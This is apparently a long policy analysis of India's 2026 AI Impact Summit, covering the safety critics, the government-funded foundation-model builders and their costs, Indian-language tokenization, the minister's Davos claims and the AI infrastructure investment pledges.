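Critics thought India had given up a good deal. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the American AI policy institute IAPS, points out that the declaration omits frontier AI, while executives at the summit were predicting human-level AI within a few years. It also calls the companies' new commitments a retreat from the risk limits promised in Seoul. Cyrus Hodes, co-founder of the group AI Safety Connect, complained at a summit-week event reported by Asianet Newsable that "the word safety keeps missing from the title," and feared that it was missing from the agenda too.

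Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reports that others criticised the declaration as too generic to protect the public. Stuart Russell, the AI researcher who had attended the unveiling of the summit's logo, was slightly more positive. According to Dawn (2026), he called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and thought the most important thing was that there were any at all.

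Ravindran denied that India had sidelined safety. He estimated that more than 60% of the summit's events dealt with access, safety, cooperation across borders and related matters. That figure is poor evidence, because a session on access to cheap computing power would count towards it. He made a better argument about priorities: AI could improve health care or schooling for hundreds of millions of people, and he thought it was the wrong approach to start the conversation with them by raising a tiny chance of human extinction.

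There is good evidence that existing safety tests leave out many people in developing countries. Partnership on AI's *Closing the assurance divide* (2026) warns that standard tests for toxic language can miss hateful speech in these countries because their makers had Western settings in mind. At the launch of a research network on AI safety in the Global South, Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission said that developers assess most models mainly in English, while India has 22 official languages. Kenya's Philip Thigo called the network "timely but also late", since developing countries had long been shut out of talks on safety, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South* (2026). For a health ministry about to adopt a chatbot, the most urgent safety question is whether it gives correct advice in the local language, and the earlier summits had done little to answer it.

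Although people in Washington could apparently see the summit as neglecting severe risks, some people in developing countries thought those risks still received too much attention. Data Privacy Brasil, in São Paulo, listed the "dominance" of existential risk and autonomous weapons among its worries on 6 February, less than two weeks before governments endorsed a declaration that mentions neither.

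The critics are right about the official text, but they can easily overstate what was lost. IAPS itself notes that several companies never published the safety plans they had promised in Seoul. Work on severe risks also continued around the summit. Bengio presented the safety report in New Delhi, and one track of sessions dealt with international coordination on AI safety. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) concludes that safety survived as a practical problem of testing and standards. That is largely true of the experts' work. But governments had used the earlier summits to tell one another that the dangers were serious and that they would work on limits, and technical sessions cannot replace those statements.

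Ravindran's argument about priorities also doesn't explain the omission. It is a reason to begin with health care and schools, but a declaration that began there could still have included a paragraph on biological weapons and cyberattacks. These risks are much less speculative than human extinction, and having few AI companies does not protect poor countries from them. A hospital is an easy target for a cyberattack, for example, if it has old software and no security staff.

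When Singh asked in June about models that could find and exploit software flaws, Ravindran said people hadn't expected the development and called it alarming for anyone who was complacent. He thought defenders could use the same models to repair their systems, provided they moved faster than attackers. But he said India would have to rely on foreign models to do this because it was unclear whether its own could, which meant that protecting the country from a severe risk depended partly on access to those models.

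Some participants had asked for both before the summit. Aguirre and Tegmark (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, wrote to the organisers to propose joint evaluations of the most dangerous capabilities, with Global South countries taking part. Speakers from Brazil and India likewise rejected the idea that safety and innovation are opposed, according to Global Network Initiative's *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety*. The Trusted AI Commons could hold some tools for these evaluations alongside its tests for bias and language, but the most sensitive ones, such as weapons-related tests, would have to stay out of an open library.

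## The Prime Minister's roundtable with twelve AI companies

The government was already paying for domestic AI models when Ravindran said that India might have to rely on foreign ones for its cyber defence. Prime Minister Narendra Modi met the first twelve organisations building the domestic models on 8 January 2026, at his official residence in New Delhi, less than six weeks before the summit.

The official account on the Prime Minister's website, PMIndia, is short and entirely positive. The companies sent chief executives and other representatives, and Ashwini Vaishnaw and Jitin Prasada attended for MeitY. The companies were working on Indian-language models, speech-to-text, text-to-audio and text-to-video, 3D images for online shops, engineering simulations, new materials and medical diagnosis. They told Modi that AI's centre of gravity was beginning to shift towards India.

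Some founders said Indian companies were moving on from applications that run on foreign models, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Indian AI Startups Pitch Global Ambitions Ahead of AI Impact Summit*. The companies' own models would handle local languages and keep costs down, which could set them apart in a market that American and Chinese companies dominate.

Modi asked for models that were ethical, unbiased, transparent and based on data privacy principles. He wanted them to promote Indian content and regional languages. He also said India could promote affordable and inclusive AI around the world, and his slogan was "Made in India, Made for the World".

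The two halves of that slogan conflict, since a model built for Hindi dialects has few obvious buyers in Brazil. Rishi Bal, an executive at BharatGen, one of the twelve companies, had argued in September 2025 that cheap models built with attention to culture could serve other markets with similar needs (Agarwal, 2025, *IndiaAI Mission grants Rs 1,500 cr boost*). The methods will probably be easier to reuse abroad than the models, because a team that has learned to train on scarce Tamil text can apply some of what it learned to Yoruba.

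The release gives no test or deadline for any of Modi's requests, although a test for bias already existed. In a March 2026 white paper from the Principal Scientific Adviser's office, Jain and Thakur describe a set of tasks that check models for stereotypes about 85 Indian identity groups. Researchers had already run these tasks on 14 popular models, so the government could have asked the twelve companies to publish their models' scores.

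In return, Modi assured the companies of "full government support" for the success of their models. The release mentions no new money, chips or government contracts. All twelve already had public backing, so his assurance was mostly a promise to continue it.

### Which selection the twelve had passed

Business Today's *PM Modi calls AI startups ‘co-architects of India’s future’ at high-powered roundtable* (2026), last updated at 3.49 that afternoon, said the twelve companies had qualified for the "AI for ALL: Global Impact Challenge", one of the summit's contests. Republic World's *PM Modi Chairs Roundtable With Indian AI Startups* (2026) used the same wording half an hour later and attributed it to the Prime Minister's Office. But the release on the Prime Minister's site says they qualified under the "Foundation Model Pillar", and by 11 January Business Today's *PM Chairs Roundtable With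 Indian AI Start-Ups* (2026) said the same.

The later version is right. Nine days before the meeting, the Press Information Bureau (PIB) had listed the organisations chosen to build foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks), and they were the same twelve. The first version of the official statement probably contained the error, which the office seems to have corrected within days.

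Even the corrected release is slightly wrong to place the pillar "in the India AI Impact Summit 2026". The pillar belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, which picked its first company in April 2025, before the summit had an agenda. The difference matters because the pillar gives companies months of computing time on thousands of chips, rather than the prize and publicity that a contest offers its winners.

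### How the government chose and paid them

The mission invited proposals in January 2025. *From Proposals to Products*, Sachdeva's August 2026 review, says applicants had to describe their technical approach, data, team and costs, and that expert committees judged them on originality, feasibility and fit with India's needs. A separate committee then approves the computing time and money for each project. The call promised grants or computing credits tied to milestones, and said the government could take shares in return, according to Outlook Business' *Govt May Take Equity Stake In AI model Makers*.

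The government had received 506 proposals by the end of April 2025. It chose Sarvam on 26 April, from an early batch of 67, and announced Soket, Gnani and Gan on 30 May. It announced the other eight in September, at the event where the summit's logo was unveiled. Sachdeva reports that 43 of the proposals were for large language models that needed at least 2,000 GPUs each. Together they would have required at least 86,000 GPUs, about twice the national pool. The government turned down most of the applicants, so the pool's later underuse isn't evidence that nobody in India wanted to train large models.

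Reports differ on how much of the computing bill the government pays. PIB gave the share as 25%, and Free Press Journal as up to 40%. Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* cites unnamed sources who said the government pays the whole bill for builders of foundation models and 40% for other users.

Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* gives Sarvam's project cost as ₹246.71 crore (about 28 million US dollars; a crore is ten million) and its subsidy as ₹98.68 crore, or 40%. According to Indian Startup News' *Sarvam AI to receive access to more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs*, the company got 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months, or about 18 million GPU-hours. That works out at ₹138 an hour, almost exactly the lowest bid for an H100, so the "project cost" was the full price of using the chips. In June 2026, Business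 Today's *India accelerates AI development by backing 12 AI projects* listed the whole ₹246.71 crore as government support.

The government therefore probably pays the entire bill, counting 40% as the ordinary subsidy and providing the rest on terms that let it ask for shares. The 25% figure is still hard to reconcile with this explanation. The calculation also confirms that the 9.3 million GPU-hours approved for 237 projects do not include the foundation models, because Sarvam's allotment alone is nearly twice that.

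### What the twelve are building

The table combines the plans that Jain and Thakur list with the support Business Today reported in June 2026. Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of the model's size.

| Organisation | What it is building | Planned parameters | Support, ₹ crore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam | General language models for public services | 105 billion, first announced as 120 billion | 246.72 |
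| Soket AI | Open-source text model for defence, health and education | 120 billion | 177.08 |
| Gnani | Voice model that works in real time | 14 billion | 177.27 |
| Gan | Text-to-speech in many languages | 70 billion | 110.03 |
| Avataar | "AI avatars" for farming, health care and government | up to 70 billion | 16.10 |
| BharatGen | Open-source models for text, speech and images | 2 billion to 1 trillion | 1,058.52 |
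| Fractal | Reasoning model for science, mathematics and medicine | up to 70 billion | 137.91 |
| Tech Mahindra | Model for Hindi and its dialects; platform for AI agents in government | 8 billion | 2.66 |
| Zenteiq | Model for engineering and scientific computing | 8 to 80 billion | 206.49 |
| Genloop | Three small models for 22 languages, one of them for content moderation | 2 billion | 2.61 |
| Intellihealth | Model that reads brain signals to screen for neurological disorders | 20 billion | 49.50 |
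| Shodh AI | Model for discovering new materials | 7 billion | 9.40 |

The release calls all twelve "start-ups", but the term doesn't fit some of them well. Tech Mahindra is one of India's largest IT services companies, and Fractal is an analytics firm founded in 2000. BharatGen isn't a company in the usual sense. *BharatGen tops Indian AI funding with Rs 9.88 billion government support* describes it as a non-profit based at IIT Bombay, and Agarwal lists nine academic institutions in its consortium. A minister has called its model "government-owned".

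BharatGen also gets nearly half of the money. Its original award of ₹988 crore came with 13,642 GPUs for a year, more than a third of the national pool. Less than a quarter of that award was for staff, data and overheads. Business Today doesn't explain why the June figure is higher. Concentrating resources is defensible if the aim is one very large model that everyone can use, but it leaves the programme heavily dependent on a single consortium.

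The twelve amounts total about ₹2,194 crore. Sachdeva puts the pillar's budget at about ₹1,971 crore, so some of the support presumably comes from the mission's separate computing budget.

### Why Indian languages are hard for a model

Three of the twelve, Zenteiq, Intellihealth and Shodh AI, are working mainly with scientific or medical data. Most of the others have to handle Indian languages, and their first difficulty is a shortage of text in those languages.

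Language models are trained on enormous amounts of text, and far more of the internet is in English than in any Indian language. BharatGen trained its first model, Param-1, on 5 trillion tokens (usually words or parts of words), but only in English and Hindi. Hindi is the easiest Indian language to cover because it has hundreds of millions of speakers. Some of the 22 languages listed in India's constitution have very little writing online. Developers can fill the gap with machine-translated English text, but a model trained on American web pages translated into Odia may contain little information about Odisha, even if it produces decent Odia.

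The writing also varies. One test that Jain and Thakur describe covers 29 languages of the region in 13 scripts. People also type Hindi in Latin letters, with no fixed spelling, and mix English into the same sentence. A patient asking about a hospital might write the Hindi word in its own script, spell it "aspatal" or "aspataal", or write "hospital". A model has to treat all of these as the same request. Many people would rather speak than type, so a model also has to handle accents and dialects. Ganesh Ramakrishnan, who leads BharatGen, told Agarwal that speech was critical because of India's literacy gap.

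The third difficulty is in the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before a model processes it. Developers build a tokenizer from a large sample of text so that it keeps common sequences of characters whole. If the sample is mostly English, "hospital" becomes a single token, while a Tamil word that rarely appears in the sample is cut into fragments.

In the worst case, the fragments are single bytes, the basic units of computer storage. Standard encoding uses one byte for an English letter and three for a Tamil character. The Tamil word for hospital, மருத்துவமனை, has 11 characters if vowel signs count separately, so it takes 33 bytes. A tokenizer with no Tamil in its vocabulary could split it into 33 tokens. Real tokenizers usually produce fewer, but the extra tokens still cost money because suppliers charge by the token and the model has to process each one.

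Suppose a national helpline gives 10 million answers a day, each 100 words long, and pays ₹100 per million tokens. The tokens per word below are illustrative assumptions. The last column is for a model that can consider up to 32,000 tokens at once. Outlook Business' *Sarvam, Gnani.AI launches advanced AI models at the IndiaAI summit* gives this limit for Sarvam's smaller new model.

| Language and tokenizer | Tokens per word | Tokens per answer | Cost per day | Words that fit in the limit |
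|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.5 | 150 | ₹150,000 | about 21,300 |
| Indian language, tokenizer built mostly on English | 6 | 600 | ₹600,000 | about 5,300 |
| Indian language, tokenizer built on Indian text | 2 | 200 | ₹200,000 | 16,000 |

The better tokenizer saves ₹400,000 a day, or about ₹146 million a year. Answers also arrive about three times as fast, because a model writes one token at a time, and the model can read a much longer document. Training gets cheaper too, because the same Tamil books become a third as many tokens.

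A tokenizer that keeps whole words in 22 languages needs a much larger vocabulary, which takes up space in the model and is a particular burden for small models like Genloop's. Foreign developers have also improved their tokenizers for Hindi and other big languages. The extra cost is therefore a good reason to build better tokenizers, but a weaker reason for India to own the whole model. The shortage of text is a stronger reason, because foreign companies have little commercial incentive to collect speech in Indian languages with few speakers.

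### The models shown in February

At least five of the twelve companies had AI systems to show by the summit. Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and BharatGen presented Param2, with 17 billion, according to ETV Bharat's *Sarvam AI And BharatGen Unveil Their Latest AI Models* (2026). Gnani launched a voice system that processes sound in more than 15 languages without first turning it into text. Fractal had a model for medical diagnosis, and Tech Mahindra had a Hindi-first model for education, built with Nvidia.

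BharatGen had made quick progress from Param-1, which had 2.9 billion parameters and covered two languages. On 5 February the science minister, Jitendra Singh, told parliament that BharatGen's text model would cover all 22 listed languages within the month, according to Daily Excelsior's *Dr Jitendra updates RS about Bharat GenAI*. Sachdeva records that Param2 supports 22 languages, though that doesn't mean it works equally well in each. BharatGen's promised trillion-parameter model would be nearly 60 times larger than Param2.

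Sarvam's two models have the best-documented test results. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The larger one uses about 10 billion of its 106 billion, so it takes much less computation to run than its size suggests.

The company's own results are impressive. Sachdeva reports that the larger model scored 90.6% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and 98.6% on Math500, which has 500 mathematics problems. According to CIOL's *Sarvam launches open weight AI models built for multilingual India*, the model also beat DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini on a test of multi-step tasks. Those rivals date from the first half of 2025, so they were already old by the field's standards. Sarvam acknowledged that its model trailed some competitors on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults.

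In April a less favorable outside evaluation, Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), gave the two models 18 and 12 on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, knowledge and coding into one score. The leading models scored far higher. A model can score more than 90 on MMLU but only 18 on the index because most strong models do well on MMLU and the index uses harder tests.

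Still, Sarvam is a small company, and it more than doubled its previous model's score of 8. It had adapted that model from one by the French company Mistral, but it trained the new ones from scratch in India, on chips from the IndiaAI Mission, and released them under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them.

These tests are largely or entirely in English, so they don't measure performance in Indian languages, which is what India was mainly paying for. Sachdeva reports that when judges compared two models' answers to the same question on Indian-language text, they preferred Sarvam's about 90% of the time. That result depends heavily on who the judges are and which rivals the company chooses, and Sachdeva's review identifies neither. It would be more convincing if outsiders ran Sarvam's models and the best foreign ones on MILU, an exam-style test in 11 Indian languages that includes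 questions from state-level exams on local history, festivals and law.

### The second roundtable

Modi held another roundtable on 20 February, the last scheduled day of the summit, with sixteen companies. PMIndia's *PM holds roundtable with CEOs of AI and deeptech startups* lists health care, farming, cybersecurity and space among their fields. None of the twelve companies from the January roundtable is among those named in Open Magazine's *India AI Summit 2026*.

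This meeting was mostly about using AI models, unlike the January meeting, which was mostly about building them. Guests included Adalat AI, which makes transcription tools for courts, and SatSure, which analyses satellite images. Modi again asked for products that fit India's needs and spoke about using AI to provide higher education in students' mother tongues. According to News On AIR's *PM Modi Chairs AI and Deeptech Startup Roundtable at Seva Teerth* (2026), he also called for strong data governance, warned about misinformation and encouraged trust in domestic products. At least four of the sixteen companies (Abridge, Credo AI, Glean and Rubrik) have their headquarters in the United States.

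The change of guests fits the summit's emphasis on deployment. But it also meant Modi met the two groups separately, even though the companies building applications were the obvious first customers for the companies building models.

### Where the companies stood later in 2026

Sarvam did best with investors. It raised $234 million in the first part of a funding round that valued it at about $1.5 billion, according to Free Press Journal. At that valuation, the government's expected 1–2% stake, from debentures that convert into shares, would be worth $15–30 million on paper, compared with roughly $28 million of public support for the company.

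In June the American government restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Business Today reported that Indian technology leaders responded by urging the country to build its own models. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, but the episode added a new argument for the programme by showing that a foreign government could cut off a model that Indian companies used.

Domestic models only partly protect against this. Sarvam's models could keep a translation service or a government helpline running, but in April they were too far behind the leading models to replace them in demanding work. Domestic models also depend on imported chips, as Sachdeva points out, and BharatGen built Param2 with Nvidia's software. Chips already in India would keep working after an export ban, though, whereas a model that runs on a foreign company's servers can become unavailable overnight.

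By July the government had widened its support to 20 proposals, twelve for large language models and eight for small ones, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models Under IndiaAI Mission*. Kotak Neo's *Government Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models Under IndiaAI Mission* reports that developers had publicly released five of the models. This is a reasonable pace, since the government had chosen most of the first twelve less than a year earlier.

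In August, Sachdeva found little concrete evidence that ministries or large companies had adopted the models, and little public data on how often developers used them through AIKosh, the national repository. Sachdeva recommended publishing regular adoption figures and a dashboard of each project's milestones. The government already ties its payments to those milestones, so it should have much of the information.

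## The minister's case in Davos

Twelve days after Modi met the model builders, Ashwini Vaishnaw was in Davos, Switzerland, where the World Economic Forum gathers politicians and executives every January. He had less than four weeks left to fill the summit, and he also wanted foreign companies to invest in Indian data centres and chip plants.

### The meetings

Vaishnaw met at least five senior people from the AI industry: IBM head Arvind Krishna, Google Cloud head Thomas Kurian, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, Joel Kaplan, who runs global affairs at Meta, and Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI. He asked Hassabis and Lehane for "active participation" in the summit, and Hassabis wrote on X that he looked forward to continuing their conversation there, according to Asianet Newsable's *Davos WEF* (2026).

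The other talks were mostly about business. IBM is a partner in India's plans for more advanced chips. Kaplan described what Meta was doing to protect its users from deepfakes. Vaishnaw, who is also railways minister, discussed ports with the shipping company Maersk and railway modernisation with Honeywell, according to Republic World's *India Received Strong Endorsement in Areas of Semiconductors, AI*.

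AI Spectrum India (2026) reports that the minister repeated the summit's official aims in his pitch, and that he thought India should build the tools for regulating AI as well as AI itself. He also promised investment announcements in New Delhi.

There were few new investment announcements in Davos. The $15 billion Google data centre discussed in the talks with Kurian had been public since October. Vaishnaw said that "practically every company" he met was optimistic about India (Storyboard18, 2026), but this is a minister's account of private conversations.

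Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, spoke in New Delhi in February, according to Digital India (2026). Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), spoke there on 19 February, according to South Asian Herald (2026). She came even though she and Vaishnaw had had the best-known argument of his week in Davos.

### Who put India in the second group

The argument took place on Tuesday 20 January in a session called "AI Power Play, No Referees". The transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Power Play, No Referees* (2026) shows that Georgieva did not call India a second-tier AI power, although many Indian outlets reported that she had.

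Georgieva spoke first. She sorted countries into those that make AI happen, those that watch it happen and those that wonder what is happening. She described an IMF index of how ready countries are for AI, with the United States, Denmark and Singapore at the top. She mentioned India and Saudi Arabia as emerging economies "in the higher spectrum" but didn't assign either to any of the three groups.

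The moderator, Ian Bremmer, who runs the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, introduced India as an AI player "but clearly in the second grouping that Kristalina's talking about". He asked how far it could chart its own course between the United States and China.

Vaishnaw replied, "Actually, clearly in the first group." He listed five layers of AI that India was working on and cited rankings from Stanford University. He then rejected "your classification" just after mentioning the IMF's criteria, so it was easy to think he was correcting Georgieva. Later in the session, the Saudi investment minister, Khalid Al-Falih, said his country belonged in the first group too. Georgieva pointed out that she had put neither country in the second.

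Business Standard's *India is in top tier of AI economies, not second rung* (2026) attributed the remark to Georgieva, as did the state broadcaster. Kanchwala's *'India Clearly In First Group Of AI Powers'* (2026) correctly attributed it to the moderator. Georgieva told NDTV that "the moderator was speculating" and called the episode a "small hiccup" (*'It Was The Moderator'*, 2026).

Reports give different dates for the session because it began at 4.30 p.m. on Tuesday in Davos, which was 9 p.m. in India. Indian outlets mostly covered it on Wednesday, and some misdated the event to Wednesday as well. The ministry's own notice, Digital India's *India in first bouquet of AI Nations, focused on diffusion and ROI* (2026), has the right date. NDTV dated Georgieva's clarification to Tuesday, "a day after" the exchange, but the exchange itself was on Tuesday, so she probably gave it on Wednesday.

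Bremmer's question had more merit than the row it caused. His first group contained only the United States and China, because he was asking which countries others have to align with. By that definition India is in the second group with all other countries, including Japan and France, however it ranks on preparedness. Vaishnaw's answer to the question about dependence was his argument about smaller models, rather than the one about Stanford.

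### Two rankings that measure different things

The IMF's AI Preparedness Index describes conditions across a whole economy. Georgieva said it covers physical infrastructure, workers' skills, how far AI spreads through the economy, and regulation and ethics. In the edition the IMF published in 2024, India scored about 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1 and ranked roughly 72nd of 174 economies, far from the top group.

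The Stanford ranking is the Global AI Vibrancy ranking, according to Outlook Business' *IT Minister Vaishnaw Rebuttles IMF’s ‘Second-Tier’ AI Country Remark on India* (2026). The ranking combines indicators of AI activity, such as research papers, notable models, private investment and hiring. In the 2025 edition, India came third with about 22 points out of 100, behind the United States with about 79 and China with about 37.

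Vaishnaw told the panel that India was third in "AI preparedness", which is closer to what the IMF tries to measure. He also said India was second in talent. That ranking apparently comes from a separate Stanford figure on how often LinkedIn members list AI skills, compared with people in similar jobs elsewhere. The figure is good evidence about Indian professionals who use LinkedIn, but most Indian workers don't use it.

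The two rankings disagree mainly because they treat country size differently. Stanford's headline ranking relies heavily on national totals, which favour large countries, while the IMF's index is closer to an average. Georgieva said China has potent capabilities but is "so big" that it can't get very high on her list. India has about 240 times as many people as Denmark, so if it had 20 times as many AI engineers, it would still have only a twelfth as many per person.

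Both rankings can be right. Stanford's is more useful to a company deciding where to hire 5,000 engineers, and the IMF's is more useful to a health ministry that wants to know whether rural clinics can use AI. The ministry's question is closer to what the summit was supposed to be about.

### The five layers

Vaishnaw also argued that India was making "very good progress" on applications, models, chips, infrastructure and energy. Al-Falih described Saudi Arabia's programme in nearly the same terms, so working on all five layers does little to distinguish India. India's position also varies a lot between layers.

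Vaishnaw's case is strongest on applications. He expected India to become the world's biggest supplier of AI services, because its IT companies already know how to study a foreign client's business and build software for it. He told Business Today that language models would become a commodity and that the value would be in using them (*India to run most AI work on sovereign models within a year*, 2026). This is a plausible forecast, but AI may do some of the work those companies now sell. At the summit, the heads of Infosys, TCS and HCL discussed whether AI agents were disrupting the usual way of selling business software.

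The minister's claims about AI models ran ahead of India's progress. He told the panel that India already had a "bouquet" of models in use across several sectors. That same week he said that India's own large language models would be unveiled at the summit (Chakravorty, 2026, *India to See Up To $150 Bn AI Infrastructure Investments in 2026*). He also predicted that within a year, by January 2027, India should be able to do most of its AI work on domestic models. Sachdeva's August review found little sign that ministries or large companies had adopted such models, so the prediction will almost certainly fail.

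Chips make up two layers, and India is good at one of them, design. Engineers there work on complex chips for Nvidia, Google, Intel and AMD, though those companies own the designs. Vaishnaw counted 24 Indian startups designing their own chips, 18 of them with venture capital.

Manufacturing is much further behind. India is starting with 28 to 90 nanometre chips (smaller numbers mean more advanced processes). Vaishnaw said these make up nearly 75% of the world's chip volume, and they go into cars, railways and household electronics. It's a sensible place to start, but such chips are of little use for training AI. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, needs a process in the 4-nanometre class. India plans to reach 7 nanometres by 2030 and 3 by 2032, so even if it keeps to schedule, it will still be unable to make a chip like the H100 in 2030.

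The early part of that plan has gone fairly well. *India's Tech Surge* reports that in January Vaishnaw expected four plants to begin commercial production during 2026. By August, three of the twelve approved or planned projects were producing chips, according to Open Magazine's *India's $20 Billion Chip Bet Enters Next Phase* (2026).

The infrastructure layer consists of the shared GPU pool and a much larger set of private data centres, most of which are still only planned. Energy got the least detail. Construction World's *India to Spotlight AI Impact and Sovereign Models at Global Summit* reports that Vaishnaw wanted private companies to help build nuclear power for AI. Nuclear plants usually take many years to build, so they are unlikely to supply the data centres that companies have promised for 2030.

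The Adani Group, an Indian conglomerate, plans 5 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2035. Running constantly, they would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year, or more than 2% of what India now generates. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the same panel that American communities had blocked $98 billion of data centre investment in a single quarter of 2025. People there wanted to know whether their electricity bills would rise and whether they would have enough water. Smith expected the same questions in other countries, but Vaishnaw didn't respond to this point.

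### Whether smaller models are enough

Vaishnaw claimed that models with 20 to 50 billion parameters can do 95% of the work. If so, a country doesn't need the largest models, and nobody gains power over India by owning one. "Can it switch off that model? Fair, switch it off," he said. He added that a 50-billion-parameter model runs on one GPU and that a 30-billion one doesn't need a GPU.

A parameter usually takes two bytes, so a model with 30 billion parameters takes 60 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the model fits on one chip with 20 GB to spare. Developers can compress a model by storing each parameter in one byte or half a byte, usually with some loss of quality.

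| Parameters | Two bytes each | One byte each | Half a byte each | 80 GB GPUs needed at two bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB | 1 |
| 50 billion | 100 GB | 50 GB | 25 GB | 2 |
| 105 billion | 210 GB | 105 GB | 53 GB | 3 |
| 120 billion | 240 GB | 120 GB | 60 GB | 4, as 3 leave no spare room |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB | more than 25 |

Vaishnaw's claim that a 50-billion-parameter model can run on one GPU holds only if the developer compresses the model or buys a chip with more memory.

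The spare 20 GB matters too, because the model uses it to store data about every conversation. A typical model of this size needs about 0.2 MB per token, so 20 GB holds roughly 100,000 tokens. That is enough for 50 conversations of 2,000 tokens each, or for only three people asking about very long documents.

Running the model without a GPU is possible but slow. To write each token, a standard model has to read all its parameters from memory. An H100 can read 60 GB about 55 times a second. A server with ordinary processors might manage five, which gives one user about two and a half words a second in an Indian language with a good tokenizer. This would be impractical for a national helpline. Ten million answers a day, at 200 tokens each, would take about 23,000 tokens a second, or some 4,600 such servers if each handles one answer at a time. Compression helps a lot, and so does a mixture-of-experts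 design like Sarvam's. But a GPU can also serve dozens of people at once, so it is usually cheaper for a busy public service.

The 95% is harder to check. Vaishnaw gave no source for it, and a few minutes later he said that a 30-billion-parameter model was good for 80% of the work. The general idea is reasonable, because much of what a government wants from AI is translation, transcription, sorting forms and answering questions from a known set of documents, and small models can do these well. Georgieva illustrated the value of such routine work by saying that the IMF had cut its translation and interpretation staff from 200 to 50 because of AI, though she didn't say what size of model it used.

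But the remaining 5% of tasks could be worth more than their number suggests, because they could include the most demanding software engineering, scientific research and the cyber defence for which Ravindran thought India might need foreign models. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Vaishnaw's hopes for applications. A small Indian model may serve a clerk in Lucknow perfectly well, but an Indian IT company bidding for a contract in Frankfurt competes with firms that use the best model available, so whether its own model is "good enough" depends on what those firms have.

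Small models still depend partly on large ones. Developers often improve a small model by training it on a larger one's answers, so somebody has to keep building the larger ones.

India's own programme doesn't follow the minister's advice on model size. Chakravorty reports that Vaishnaw was planning twelve models of 50 to 120 billion parameters each, mostly above the range he recommended on the panel. The government's list is more varied, with models from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. This is probably a better policy than keeping to the recommended range, since a speech model and a model for scientific research have no reason to be the same size.

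The question of cut-offs came up again before the session ended, when Pranjal Sharma, an Indian columnist, reminded the panel that an Indian company had lost its digital services within seconds. Smith wanted governments to agree to keep such cut-offs out of trade disputes. Indian technology leaders called for more domestic models in June, after the restrictions on Claude Fable 5, so they evidently didn't think the existing ones covered 95% of their needs.

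### From $70 billion to $250 billion

Vaishnaw's most quoted number in Davos was the $70 billion of confirmed investment in AI infrastructure that he said India had. He said the country expected more within twelve months. News On AIR's *World looks at India as a key driver of global innovation* (2026) puts the additional amount at $50 billion. Chakravorty's report puts it at $50–80 billion, which is the source of the forecast of "up to $150 billion" by the end of 2026. According to Outlook Business, the investment covered chips and power as well as data centres.

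The $70 billion looks very much like the sum of three pledges made before Davos. Fortune (2026) lists $15 billion from Google over five years, $17.5 billion from Microsoft over four and $35 billion from Amazon by 2030, a total of $67.5 billion. Amazon's figure probably includes a lot that isn't AI. Amazon added $13 billion in the summer, and a little over $21 billion of its new $48 billion total was for AI and cloud infrastructure, according to Prokerala's *India's AI ambitions get boost from nearly $80 billion Big Tech investments* (2026).

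The official numbers then rose quickly, and what they counted kept changing.

| Date in 2026 | Figure | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January | $70 billion, plus $50–80 billion | commitments, plus investment expected within a year |
| 30 January | about $140 billion | commitments expected by the end of the summit |
| 17 February | more than $200 billion | investment "likely" over two years |
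| 20 February | over $250 billion, plus $20 billion | infrastructure pledges, plus venture capital |
| 2 March | over $200 billion | investment expected in infrastructure, models, hardware and applications |
| 2 September | about $200 billion | investment expected in data centres |

In January, Vaishnaw predicted that the $70 billion would double to $140 billion, the news agency PTI reported. The Press Information Bureau published the two-year forecast during the summit, and Entrepreneur India's *India to See Over $200 Billion in AI Investments* (2026) described it as expected investment rather than money already received. The Tribune reported the totals that Vaishnaw announced on 20 February. Ten days later, an official statement again gave the figure as $200 billion.

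Two Indian companies account for 84% of the $250 billion pledged by February. Reliance Industries pledged $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035, according to The Morung Express' *Over $200 billion to be infused in creating AI-related infra in India* (2026). Foreign companies, whom Vaishnaw had gone to Davos to persuade, can have supplied only a small part of the rise since January.

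The five pledges from Reliance, Adani, Google, Microsoft and Amazon come to about $40 billion a year if each company spreads its spending evenly over the period of its pledge. Spending would probably be lower at first, because data centre projects usually start slowly. The Davos forecast was too low if it referred to pledges made by the end of 2026, but far too high if it referred to money spent.

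### What companies have contracted and built since

Companies kept announcing new plans after the summit. In June AirTrunk, a data centre company owned by foreign investors, promised to invest more than $30 billion in 5 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, according to Free Press Journal's *AirTrunk Announces $30 Billion Investment To Build 5GW AI-Driven Data Centre Infrastructure* (2026). In July the IT company HCLTech planned a $4.4 billion AI data centre in Odisha with Sarvam and the state government, according to Hsiao's *India's HCLTech plans US$4.4B AI data center* (2026).

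One big project did begin in Davos, though Vaishnaw had no known part in it. Telangana's chief minister, Revanth Reddy, met the chairman of the Tata Group there in January. In September a Tata company announced an AI data centre campus of up to 1 gigawatt in Hyderabad that would cost it and its partners up to ₹70,000 crore, or roughly $8 billion. The Pioneer's *Tata group to build 1GW AI data centre campus in Hyderabad* (2026) traces the project to that meeting and says Telangana competed with five other states for it.

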